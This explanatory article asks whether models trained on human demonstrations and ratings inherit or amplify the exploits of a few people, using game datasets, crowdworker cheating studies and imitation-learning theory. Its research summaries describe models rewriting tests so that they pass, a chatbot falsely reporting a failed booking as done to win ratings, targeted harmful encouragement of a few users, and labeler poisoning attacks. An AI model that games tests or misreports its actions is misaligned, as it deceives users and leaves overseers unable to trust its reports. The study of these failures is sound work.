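# Do models trained on human demonstrations and preferences inherit the exploits of a few people?

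## What does it mean for a model to inherit an exploit from a few people?

Many machine-learning models, including game-playing agents, robots and chatbots, learn their behaviour from people. Developers train them to copy the recorded behaviour of people called demonstrators, to produce more of the kind of output that people called labelers prefer, or both. Labelers compare or rate outputs, either as paid workers or as ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up button. Large collections of such data usually include data from some people who use glitches, cheat, or answer dishonestly.

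In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) published recordings of about 1.5 million games of NetHack, a famously hard dungeon-exploration game, that some 48,000 people had played on a public server. Some players would start a game, look at the randomly generated character, and quit at once if it was weak. One player survived so long that the turn counter, a 32-bit number, overflowed and went negative. The researchers removed these games from the dataset, filtering out the quick quits by dropping games of fewer than ten turns that ended in quitting or escaping.

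Now suppose nobody cleans the data. A developer trains a model on 1,000 recordings of a simpler dungeon game, and in each the player comes to a locked gate. In 950 of them the player hunts for the key. In the other 50, or 5%, the player pushes against a corner of the wall where a bug lets the character slip through, and reaches the exit much faster. The model might then go through the wall never, in 5% of games, or nearly always, depending on how the developer trains it and measures the result.

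### How a model learns from people

A policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. At the gate, a policy might give a 90% probability to searching for the key and 10% to pushing at the wall. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply.

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as the demonstrators did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model predicts what a person did in a recorded situation, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error. Developers of language models call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, used it to build an agent for the shooting game Counter-Strike. They trained the agent on 95 hours of play by strangers on public servers, then on a few hours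 of play by one strong player. The method is efficient because every recorded situation comes with the action to predict, so the agent needs no trial and error, but the method doesn't test whether that action was a good one. In the gate example, the prediction error is smallest when the policy assigns the wall a probability of about 5%.

Preference learning starts from judgements rather than demonstrations. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A labeler might watch two clips of the gate and pick the better. Developers then train a reward model, which scores each clip to predict which one labelers would prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a labeler prefers a clip with score a to one with score b as 1 / (1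 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Labelers who pick the wall clip therefore raise its score, whether they find it clever or want to spoil the model.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward model or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more probable. An automatic check might measure the time taken to reach the exit. If the developer rewards speed, a policy that tries the wall in one game out of twenty will get its best scores in those games, and training will make it try the wall more often. Training can't reinforce this behavior if the policy never tries the wall.

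Reward hacking is when a model earns reward through an exploit instead of doing the task. Liu and colleagues describe the common safeguard against it, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, typically the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. In the gate example, that reference policy already goes through the wall 5% of the time, so the penalty keeps the trained policy close to one that sometimes uses the glitch.

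### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the measure in use but defeats the purpose of the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for one small task. A language model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives a file for the solution and a second file with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An attempt counts as hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, for instance because the model rewrote the test so that it always passes. Few tasks outside the laboratory have a true reward that is this easy to compute. For the rest, someone has to judge what the task was for.

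An honest mistake usually lowers the score, as when a player loses time searching the wrong room for the key. Unskilled players make many such mistakes, and low skill is common. The median game in the NetHack collection that Hambro and colleagues published scored 836 points, well below the 2,000 needed to rank above beginner. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model a weak demonstrator as a mixture of the best policy and purely random action, with more randomness for weaker players. Such random errors are spread across many different actions, whereas an exploiter repeats one unusual action at the same spot and gets a high score for it.

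A developer who keeps only high-scoring games will filter out beginners but not players who score highly by using an exploit. The script that Pearce and Zhu used to record Counter-Strike followed whichever player was currently doing best on the server, which is a sensible way to find skilled players. If a glitch had raised scores on a server, the script would have favoured the people who used it.

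Unusual but legitimate choices are harder to separate from exploits. In about 0.04% of the NetHack games, the player never wore armour, and some people try to win with as low a score as possible, for the challenge. These players are still pursuing the game's own goal. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, write the distinction into their rules. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) describes "glitchless" runs, which must keep largely to what the game's developers intended, and "Any%" runs, which may reach the ending by any means, including a bug that takes the player to the closing credits before they have completed a single level.

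Players disagree about where cheating begins. Backus (2025), in *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, concluded from earlier research that the answer depends on context and opinion. The six players Backus interviewed objected mainly when a glitch harmed someone else's game, but they were recruited through acquaintances and don't represent players in general. What counts as an exploit in training data also depends on context. The same recording of a player slipping through a wall shows an exploit if the developer wants a model that explores dungeons, and good play if the developer wants an Any% speedrunner.

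### Four kinds of minority

When demonstrators exploit a task, their demonstrations contain the exploit itself, which a model can then copy. The glitch users at the gate are an example. In much of the research, the demonstrators are language models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples for Khalifa and colleagues, and it sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution.

Paid workers who cut corners want the fee for less effort, and have no particular wish to change the model. Today they often pass the task to a chatbot, which puts the chatbot's habits into the data under a human label. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed machine-written responses. Workers who instead give hurried or random answers mostly add noise.

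Some labelers lie to steer the model, and their answers all push it in the same direction. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated two kinds of bad labeler on crowdworkers' messages. Their "lazy troll" adds random errors to the labels, while their "gaslight troll" submits only harmful messages that are hard to recognise and marks them all as safe. A liar doesn't have to flip every answer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, constructed a case in which one labeler gains great influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. They proved that under one existing training method, a single such labeler can in the worst case make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The theorem applies to idealised labelers and doesn't estimate how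 often real ones behave this way.

Users can be sincere and still be led to reward bad behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, but the chatbot says the booking went through. The user cannot see the failure, so they are pleased and give a good rating. Nobody demonstrates this exploit to the chatbot, which finds it by chance and has it reinforced by the ratings. "Inheriting" here means learning to exploit a weakness in people's judgement.

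Some real users are hard to classify as either deceived or deliberate. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user responds approvingly after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, works. The user wanted the harmful answer and gave honest feedback on it.

### Dilution, inheritance and amplification

The contamination share is the fraction of the training data that shows the exploit or carries a dishonest label. At the gate, this share is 5%. The trained model has inherited the exploit if it goes through the wall in about 5% of its games, diluted it if it does so in clearly fewer, and amplified it if it does so in clearly more.

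Even the share of the data that contains an exploit depends on whether we count people, games or moves. The 50 glitch games could come from 50 people or from two enthusiasts. They could also be much shorter or longer than the rest, which matters because a model learns from individual moves. The NetHack game with the overflowing counter was one of 1.5 million games, but a counter of that size overflows only after about 2.1 billion turns, and the median game lasted 3,766 turns. Hambro and colleagues removed it partly because it might bias the whole dataset.

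Training can also amplify traits that aren't exploits. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories by Reddit users, then used reinforcement learning to make its stories rate better with a language model judge. About 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of the trained model's stories. None of the writers had cheated, but training on the judge's preferences made a minority style the model's usual one.

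A single pair of percentages can mislead if it combines different situations. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 games take place on an ice level where the key is very hard to find, and that 40 of the 50 glitch games happen there. The exploiters are then a local majority, meaning a group that is small overall but supplies most of the data for one situation. The table shows how a model that copied the data perfectly would behave if it sampled actions according to their probabilities, and if it always took the most likely action.

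| Where the gate is | Recorded games | Glitch in the data | Policy draws at random | Policy takes likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice level | 60 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Other levels | 940 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| All levels | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Almost nothing has happened on the bottom line. On the ice level, the policy that takes the most likely action never looks for the key. If a tester ran half the trials on ice, the overall glitch rate would be 34% or 50%, with no change in the model. Williams and colleagues found a more extreme case with simulated users. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Averaged over all users, the chatbot would have looked nearly harmless.

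The way a system turns probabilities into actions, called its sampling method, can hide a behaviour or exaggerate it. Pearce and Zhu noticed that reloading, jumping and firing seldom reached a probability of 50% at any moment, so an agent that always took the likelier option would hardly ever do them. They had the agent draw those actions at random instead. Always taking the likeliest action would hide a rare glitch for the same reason, although the policy would still contain it. Once an exploit is the majority behaviour, the same rule exaggerates it. One model that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning hacked its test in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the likeliest next word, and in 85.0% when it sampled from its own probabilities.

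The stage of training makes the largest difference. About 1.2% of the o4-mini examples in that study contained a hack. After supervised fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked, which on its own would count as dilution. After reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, two of them hacked in more than 96% of attempts, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Damani and colleagues ran the same task with a smaller model and hacks in 10% of the examples, again from o4-mini. That model also hacked little after imitation and more than 96% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning.

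A high rate of hacking at the end of training does not prove that the examples caused it. Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to eight models that had seen no examples, and two learned to hack anyway. One of those two was the model that Damani and colleagues used. To measure how much of a model's hacking comes from the exploiters in its data, a researcher also needs the rate in a model trained the same way without their examples.

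## How common are exploiters and cheats in human training data?

Published estimates of bad data in human datasets range from about 1% to more than 80%, depending on whom the researchers studied and what they counted. Few researchers have tried to count actual exploits, so most of these figures measure something close to exploitation, such as rudeness or chatbot use.

### Game records

The demonstrators in the NetHack collection were ordinary people who played for their own reasons between 2009 and 2020. NetHack players use the term "start-scumming" for restarting until the game gives them a good character. Hambro and colleagues filtered out the discarded starts but do not report how many they removed, so the share of start-scumming is unknown. The filter removes only those discarded starts. If a player restarts thirty times and then plays the thirty-first character to the end, that game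 stays in the collection, with a better starting character than chance would usually give.

The game with the overflowing turn counter was easier to find because no real game can last a negative number of turns. The same check would have missed a game that stopped at two billion turns. The researchers also removed the files of players with highly offensive names, who accounted for less than 0.1% of the games. None of these filters targets bugs that players used mid-game, which would be most like the hole in the wall at the locked gate.

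### Conversations with chatbots

Meta opened its experimental chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022, and Ju and colleagues studied a sample of what people typed to it. Paid online crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The other poor messages were off topic, nonsensical or bad in some other way.

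The researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large online task marketplace, label 527 individual messages from 81 conversations. Three workers answered "Is the last message a good response?" for each message, and the majority answer became its label. Workers had to pass a test first. The researchers also hid a conversation with a known answer among the tasks and discarded all answers from workers who got it wrong.

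The 31% is an upper limit on trolling in that sample rather than an estimate of it. Some users change the subject out of boredom or are rude because the chatbot has annoyed them, without wanting to corrupt the model. These users also gave no labels, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have labelled dishonestly. In the same paper's simulated benchmark, SafetyMix, trolls make up half of the mix, but the researchers chose that share.

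### Paid training work

Journalists have documented cheating among the paid workers who train commercial models, though they could not measure how common it is. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which suggests a regular problem.

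OpenAI's projects employ reviewers to check other contractors' work. The reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they are not allowed to tell suspected contractors what raised the suspicion. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Removing a contractor does not by itself remove that person's earlier answers from the training data.

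A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose and sometimes chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people rated the prompts too. This account is first-hand, but it comes from one anonymous interview.

Inc. magazine reported in 2025 on spam in a programme at Scale AI, a data-labelling company that then worked for Google. The programme was meant to employ experts in relevant fields. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents obtained by Inc. described contributors flooding it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Many spammers still got paid. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had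 the required degrees, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team.

A Scale spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Former workers told Inc. that there were too few people to catch all the spam. Both could be true, since safeguards can stop most spam and still let some through. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains errors in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence. Similarly, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points out that 404 Media's account doesn't prove that the contractors' AI use degraded OpenAI's models.

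### Measured AI use by crowdworkers

Researchers who hire crowdworkers have better numbers, at least for one way of cutting corners, having a chatbot do the task, but many of them are guessing from writing style. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed machine-written answers. Of these, 64% cited an AI-like writing style as a sign, and only nine had been told by workers that they used a chatbot.

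In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy. They recruited the participants in July and August 2025 from Mechanical Turk and from Prolific, a rival platform with a better reputation for quality. The survey page logged keystrokes, tab switches, and any text that participants copied or pasted. Xu and Malkin counted a participant as an AI user if a chatbot seemed to have helped with at least one written answer. They could not confirm these judgements or distinguish people who had a chatbot write the answer from people who had it correct their grammar.

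Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use more directly. They persuaded 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to share their chat histories and records of completed studies. The researchers matched the two by time and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. The classifications agreed fairly well with human annotations on a test set of 100 submissions.

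They also surveyed 2,500 other workers and asked some of them directly about AI use. The rest saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. Adding "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool" to a list raises the average count by the share of people who have used one.

| Study | People and method | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
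| Sehgal and colleagues | 504 Prolific workers, direct question | Workers who had ever used AI on a study | 11% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,996 Prolific workers, lists of statements | Workers who had ever used AI on a study | 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 weekly ChatGPT users, chat histories | Workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | The same 408 workers, chat histories | Share of their 712,930 submissions with AI help | 1% |
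| Xu and Malkin | 50 Prolific workers, browser records | Workers with AI help on a written answer | Under 10% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 Mechanical Turk workers, browser records | Workers with AI help on a written answer | Over 80% |

Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, few used it regularly, and only 1% of the group's submissions were assisted. Twenty-one workers, 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, more than 200 each. Without them, the overall rate would fall to 0.4%. If such heavy users favour one type of task, they could be the majority there even though the overall rate is low.

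The platform and the task explain much of the remaining variation. Xu and Malkin gave both platforms the same five-minute survey and got opposite results. Their survey also asked for written answers, which a chatbot can supply in seconds, whereas the 1% figure covers more than 127,000 studies of every kind. When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use.

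The 1% could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, and three-quarters of the workers said they used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it on studies more than the average worker does. The researchers also counted AI help whether or not the study allowed it, so some of these submissions broke no rule. The workers were mainly research participants, so the figure doesn't apply to contractors at Mercor or Scale, who do different work under different checks.

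### Why cheating pays

Crowdwork platforms usually pay a fixed sum per task, so a worker who finishes faster earns more per hour. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for their five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. A worker who used a chatbot to finish it in two minutes would earn $37.50 an hour.

Workers who use AI on surveys run little risk of losing their pay. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, against 99.7% of the others. At that rate, the chance of rejection would cost a worker half a cent per survey on average. In the 60 cases where the study's instructions explicitly banned AI and the payment decision was recorded, the researchers paid every time. This also weakens the common safeguard of hiring only workers with good approval records. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms and still flagged most of their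 participants on Mechanical Turk.

Workers paid by the hour have less reason to rush, but they can still have a reason to cheat. International Business Times reports that some of OpenAI's rating work pays more than $50 an hour. One contractor who had lost such work told Cox that they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

Anonymous workers are harder to hold responsible. Training platforms pay people in rich countries more for the same work, which has created a black market in accounts. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as buyers and sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people traded accounts for Outlier, a platform that Scale owns. One dealer said they had ten false accounts ready for work each day, and another said the company had blocked 40 of theirs. Neither dealer is a reliable source, and a third took the reporters' $100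 without handing over an account. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

A worker on a borrowed account may still do good work. One of them told the reporters that accounts were suspended for poor work. But when several people share an account, or one person runs many, a developer can't easily trace bad answers to the person who gave them. Landymore also reports that some of Scale's banned spammers came back by hiding their location with a VPN.

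### What the counts miss

Suppose a share p of the answers is dishonest, and a check catches a fraction d of those while wrongly flagging a fraction f of the honest ones. The check will then flag this share of all answers:

flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

If 10% of answers are dishonest and a check catches 30% of them with no false alarms, it flags 3% of all answers, less than a third of the true figure. If it also flags 5% of the honest answers, the total rises to 7.5%, and most of the flagged answers are honest. A published rate can be too high or too low, but either way it misses careful cheats, because the check catches almost none of them.

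Workers can easily avoid the usual checks. They can retype a chatbot's answer instead of pasting it, change the punctuation, and wait a few minutes before submitting. Ratings and comparisons are even harder to check, because a click has no writing style. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions. If Cox's saboteur picks the worse of two replies, the choice looks the same as an honest labeler's unusual taste.

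Chat histories get around some of this, but only for people willing to share them. Of the 767 ChatGPT users who had donated their histories for an earlier study, 425 later shared their Prolific records. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is reassuring, but the heaviest cheats may still have opted out.

### Effects on trained models

Hambro and colleagues trained agents on the NetHack games, but the agents played too badly for their play to be much evidence about inherited exploits. The human recordings show the screen but not the keys players pressed, so the researchers first had to train a model to guess each action. The agent that then imitated the human games scored 5.4 points on average, while the human average was 127,218. The researchers also did not train an agent on the unfiltered games for comparison.

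Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a model, though it is not clear that they changed the model itself. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was meant to learn more about language the more people it chatted with (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within a day it was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Lee did not explain how the attack worked, but PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it had echoed their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Echoing a phrase on command requires no learning, so a minority changed the model's own behaviour only if Tay later used those phrases with other people.

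Meta planned to retrain its chatbot *BlenderBot 3* (2022) on users' conversations in large batches rather than live, which leaves time to filter the data before each round. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, BlenderBot 3x, trained on conversations and feedback from real users, some of whom had been abusive or had tried to trick the chatbot into toxic replies. The new model did better in conversation than the old one and gave safer responses in challenging situations. The researchers had used methods designed to learn from helpful users and ignore the others, so the improvement shows that a model can benefit from data that includes trolls, but not how much harm the trolls would have done if Meta had trained on everything.

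## What does plain imitation do with a minority's behaviour?

A model trained by plain imitation on all of the data, including the exploiters', should show each behaviour roughly as often as people did in the same situation. The sampling method can then raise or lower each behaviour's share.

### Why an ideal imitator copies the mixture

Behaviour cloning usually minimises a penalty known as cross-entropy. For each recorded action, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to that action, so confident wrong predictions cost a lot. Take the 1,000 games at the locked gate, in which 5% of players go through the wall, and let q be the probability that the policy gives to the wall. The average penalty is:

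L(q) = −0.05 ln q − 0.95 ln(1 − q)

This loss is smallest when 0.05/q = 0.95/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.05. A policy with q = 0.01 would have an average loss of 0.24 per game instead of 0.20. A policy that gave the wall zero probability would incur an infinite loss the first time a recorded player used it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the general version. Suppose that k demonstrators are equally likely to have supplied each example, and that demonstrator i takes action y in situation x with probability f_i(y|x). An ideal imitator, with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, then takes the action with this probability:

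f(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

The copy's exploit rate at the gate is therefore the average of the demonstrators' rates. Fifty players who always use the wall and 950 who never do give the same result as 1,000 players who each use it one time in twenty. Skill averages out in the same way. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator of this kind never outscores its best demonstrator if it samples from its learned probabilities without altering them.

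Real models only approximate this ideal, and they approximate common behaviour better than rare behaviour. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, showed that this is because the total imitation error weights each behaviour by its share of the data. If training stops at a total error of 0.02, a behaviour that makes up 95% of the data can have an error of at most 0.021, but one that makes up 5% can have an error of up to 0.4.

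Researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The demonstrations came from another trained policy, not a person. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. When the researchers cut the demonstrations for one position to 9 and raised the other two to 27 each, the arm succeeded significantly less often at that position.

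For the same reason, the policy may perform a rare exploit clumsily if it needs exact timing, which would reduce the exploit's effect. But the usual remedy for poorly learned rare behaviours favours the exploiters. Parekh and colleagues discuss the option of giving every behaviour equal weight in training. If a developer counted hunting for the key and pushing through the wall as two behaviours, equal weighting would teach the policy to push through the wall half the time.

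Averaging causes a different problem when a policy can output only one number, such as a steering angle. If 95% of drivers go straight on and 5% turn 60 degrees, a policy that minimises squared error will turn 3 degrees, which none of the drivers did. A few very wrong recordings can shift this average a lot. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) found plain behaviour cloning fragile when part of the data is corrupt, and proposed a version that uses the median of several group averages, which extreme values shift much less.

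### What the sampling temperature does

Before a policy draws an action, the developer can sharpen or flatten its probabilities with a setting called temperature, written T. The system raises each action's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one again:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the wall's share stays at 5%. At T = 0.5, the system squares both probabilities, which gives 0.0025 for the wall and 0.9025 for the key, so the wall's share falls to about 0.3%. As T approaches zero, the policy always takes the most likely action, a method known as greedy sampling, and never uses the wall. Temperatures above 1 raise the wall's share, which reaches 19% at T = 2.

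Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. (Their proofs use a slightly different formula for temperature, but sampling still becomes greedy as temperature approaches zero.) To test how much this vote could improve on the individual voters, they trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of chess games. The demonstrators were human players on Lichess, a free online chess server, and the researchers trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They never gave the models a board, the rules or anybody's rating.

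The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. With nearly greedy sampling (T = 0.001), the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players in its training data.

The gains came mostly from avoiding blunders. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. A weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at the key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, few of them make any given blunder, so the model rarely picks it at a low temperature.

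This also suggests why the third model failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety when they included players rated up to 1500. They suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random slips. The vote can remove slips, but not a mistake that everybody makes because they misunderstand the position in the same way.

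### Why shared exploits do not cancel

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tested how inaccurate the voters can be. They simulated experts who wrote about a web of facts on fictional people and places. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. At T = 1, the model was right about as often as a single expert. With greedy sampling, it was right more than 80% of the time.

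A true answer that only 20% of the experts know can win the vote, because the other experts may split their votes among many false answers. If the other 80% split evenly among 40 false answers, each false answer gets only 2% of the vote.

Suppose that a share s of these demonstrators all use the same exploit, while the rest behave as before. The exploit then makes up s of the demonstrations, and the right answer makes up 0.2 × (1 − s). The exploit becomes the most common answer once s exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. Greedy sampling would then make it the model's only behaviour, although five-sixths of the demonstrators were trying to do the task.

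Exploiters tend to agree with one another because a bug usually works in only one way and because they pass it on. At the locked gate, the vote rules out using the hole in the wall only because the other 95% of players agree on hunting for the key. If honest players are confused and try many different things, a small group with a reliable trick can win the vote much more easily. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so real errors are rarely independent.

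### Copying one player or the whole crowd

A low exploit rate per decision can still mean a high rate per game. Suppose the dungeon has twenty locked gates in a row, and 5% of players push through the wall at every gate while everyone else always hunts for the key. A policy that uses only the current screen as input has a 5% chance of pushing through the wall at each gate, as if it copied a new randomly chosen demonstrator every time. The chance that it uses the exploit at least once in a game is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

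A policy that takes in the whole history of the game can infer which group of players it is copying. If the character went through the wall at the first gate, only the exploiters' recordings match that history, so the policy goes through the wall at the other nineteen gates too. If the character hunted for the key, only the honest players' recordings match, so the policy keeps hunting for keys. This policy exploits in 5% of its games, the same share as in the recordings.

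Both policies use the wall once per game on average, so a tester who counted exploits per gate would see no difference between them. Counting affected games instead would show that the first policy had amplified the exploit almost thirteenfold, while the second had inherited it at the same rate. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of affected games to about 5% for the first policy and 0.3% for the second.

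Most language models are closer to the second kind, since they process the whole conversation before each new word. Zhang and colleagues' chess models also processed the full record of the game, and the researchers found traces of the players' identities and of who was winning in the models' internal representations. This is some evidence that an imitator can keep different demonstrators' styles apart without labels, though the researchers did not test this with exploits.

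### Where exploiters are the local majority

Players who know about a bug go to the place where it works. Suppose a remote cave contains a glitch that produces endless gold. Exploiters, who are 5% of players, go there in every game, and other players wander in during 1% of their games. In 1,000 games, exploiters would visit 50 times and others 9.5 times on average, so exploiters would supply 84% of the data from the cave.

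Abreu and colleagues write the ideal imitator for such cases as a weighted average, f(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) f_i(y|x), where g(i|x) is the share of the data for situation x that came from demonstrator i. In the cave, the exploiters' weight is 84%, so lowering the temperature there strengthens the exploit instead of suppressing it.

| Temperature | Exploit rate at the locked gate | Exploit rate in the cave |
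|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 70% |
| 1 | 5% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 97% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

The greedy policy may seldom reach the cave when it starts from the beginning of the game, because only about 6% of the recorded games go there. A tester who watched whole games could easily conclude that the exploit had gone, even though a user who loaded a saved game inside the cave would see it every time.

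The same mechanism makes large models useful. In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a speciality and made them write more often about what they knew, much as lawyers comment more on law than other people do. With enough experts, GPT-2 reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their specialities. An exploiter resembles these experts in producing most of the data on one subject.

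The researchers proved a condition for two demonstrators, a and b, that separates the helpful case from the harmful one. A model that copies the mixture can outperform both demonstrators only if this product is positive on average over the test situations:

(reward of a − reward of b) × (data share of a − data share of b)

This condition requires whoever handles a situation better to also supply more of the data for it. Treat the exploiters as one demonstrator and everyone else as the other. Suppose they differ only in the cave, where honest play earns a true reward of 1 and the exploit earns 0. Multiplying the difference in reward by the difference in data share gives (0 − 1) × (0.84 − 0.16) = −0.68 in the cave and zero everywhere else. The condition fails, and the copy plays the real game worse than the honest players do.

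In places that only exploiters reach, such as the far side of the wall, all the demonstrations come from them. A policy that gets through the wall once by chance then has only exploiters to copy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that in general a single mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask a demonstrator what to do. These requests quickly become rarer as it learns. The safeguard depends on which demonstrator answers, because an exploiter would recommend the exploit.

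### Inferring what the demonstrators wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning copies people less directly. The algorithm looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and the developer then trains a policy to earn that reward. In a common version, based on the principle of maximum entropy, the developer describes each game by a few features, such as the time taken. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the resulting policy has the same average features as the demonstrations. If a share δ of the demonstrations is malicious, the policy has to match this average:

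average features = (1 − δ) × honest average + δ × malicious average

Suppose that honest players take 100 seconds to reach the exit and glitch users take 10. With 5% glitch users, the average is 95.5 seconds. The average would be the same if nobody had used the glitch and every player had hurried by 4.5 seconds. An algorithm that uses only the average cannot distinguish these cases, so it will put more value on speed in both. The inferred reward then applies everywhere, so the glitch users affect behaviour even on levels where the walls have no glitch.

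In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) simulated an attack of this kind in Cliff World, a small grid where an agent has to avoid a cliff. A computer generated all the demonstrations. The malicious ones earned as little true reward as possible while their features stayed within a set distance of those of the honest ones. When 10% of the 1,000 demonstrations were malicious, the trained policy's average return fell by about 10 points.

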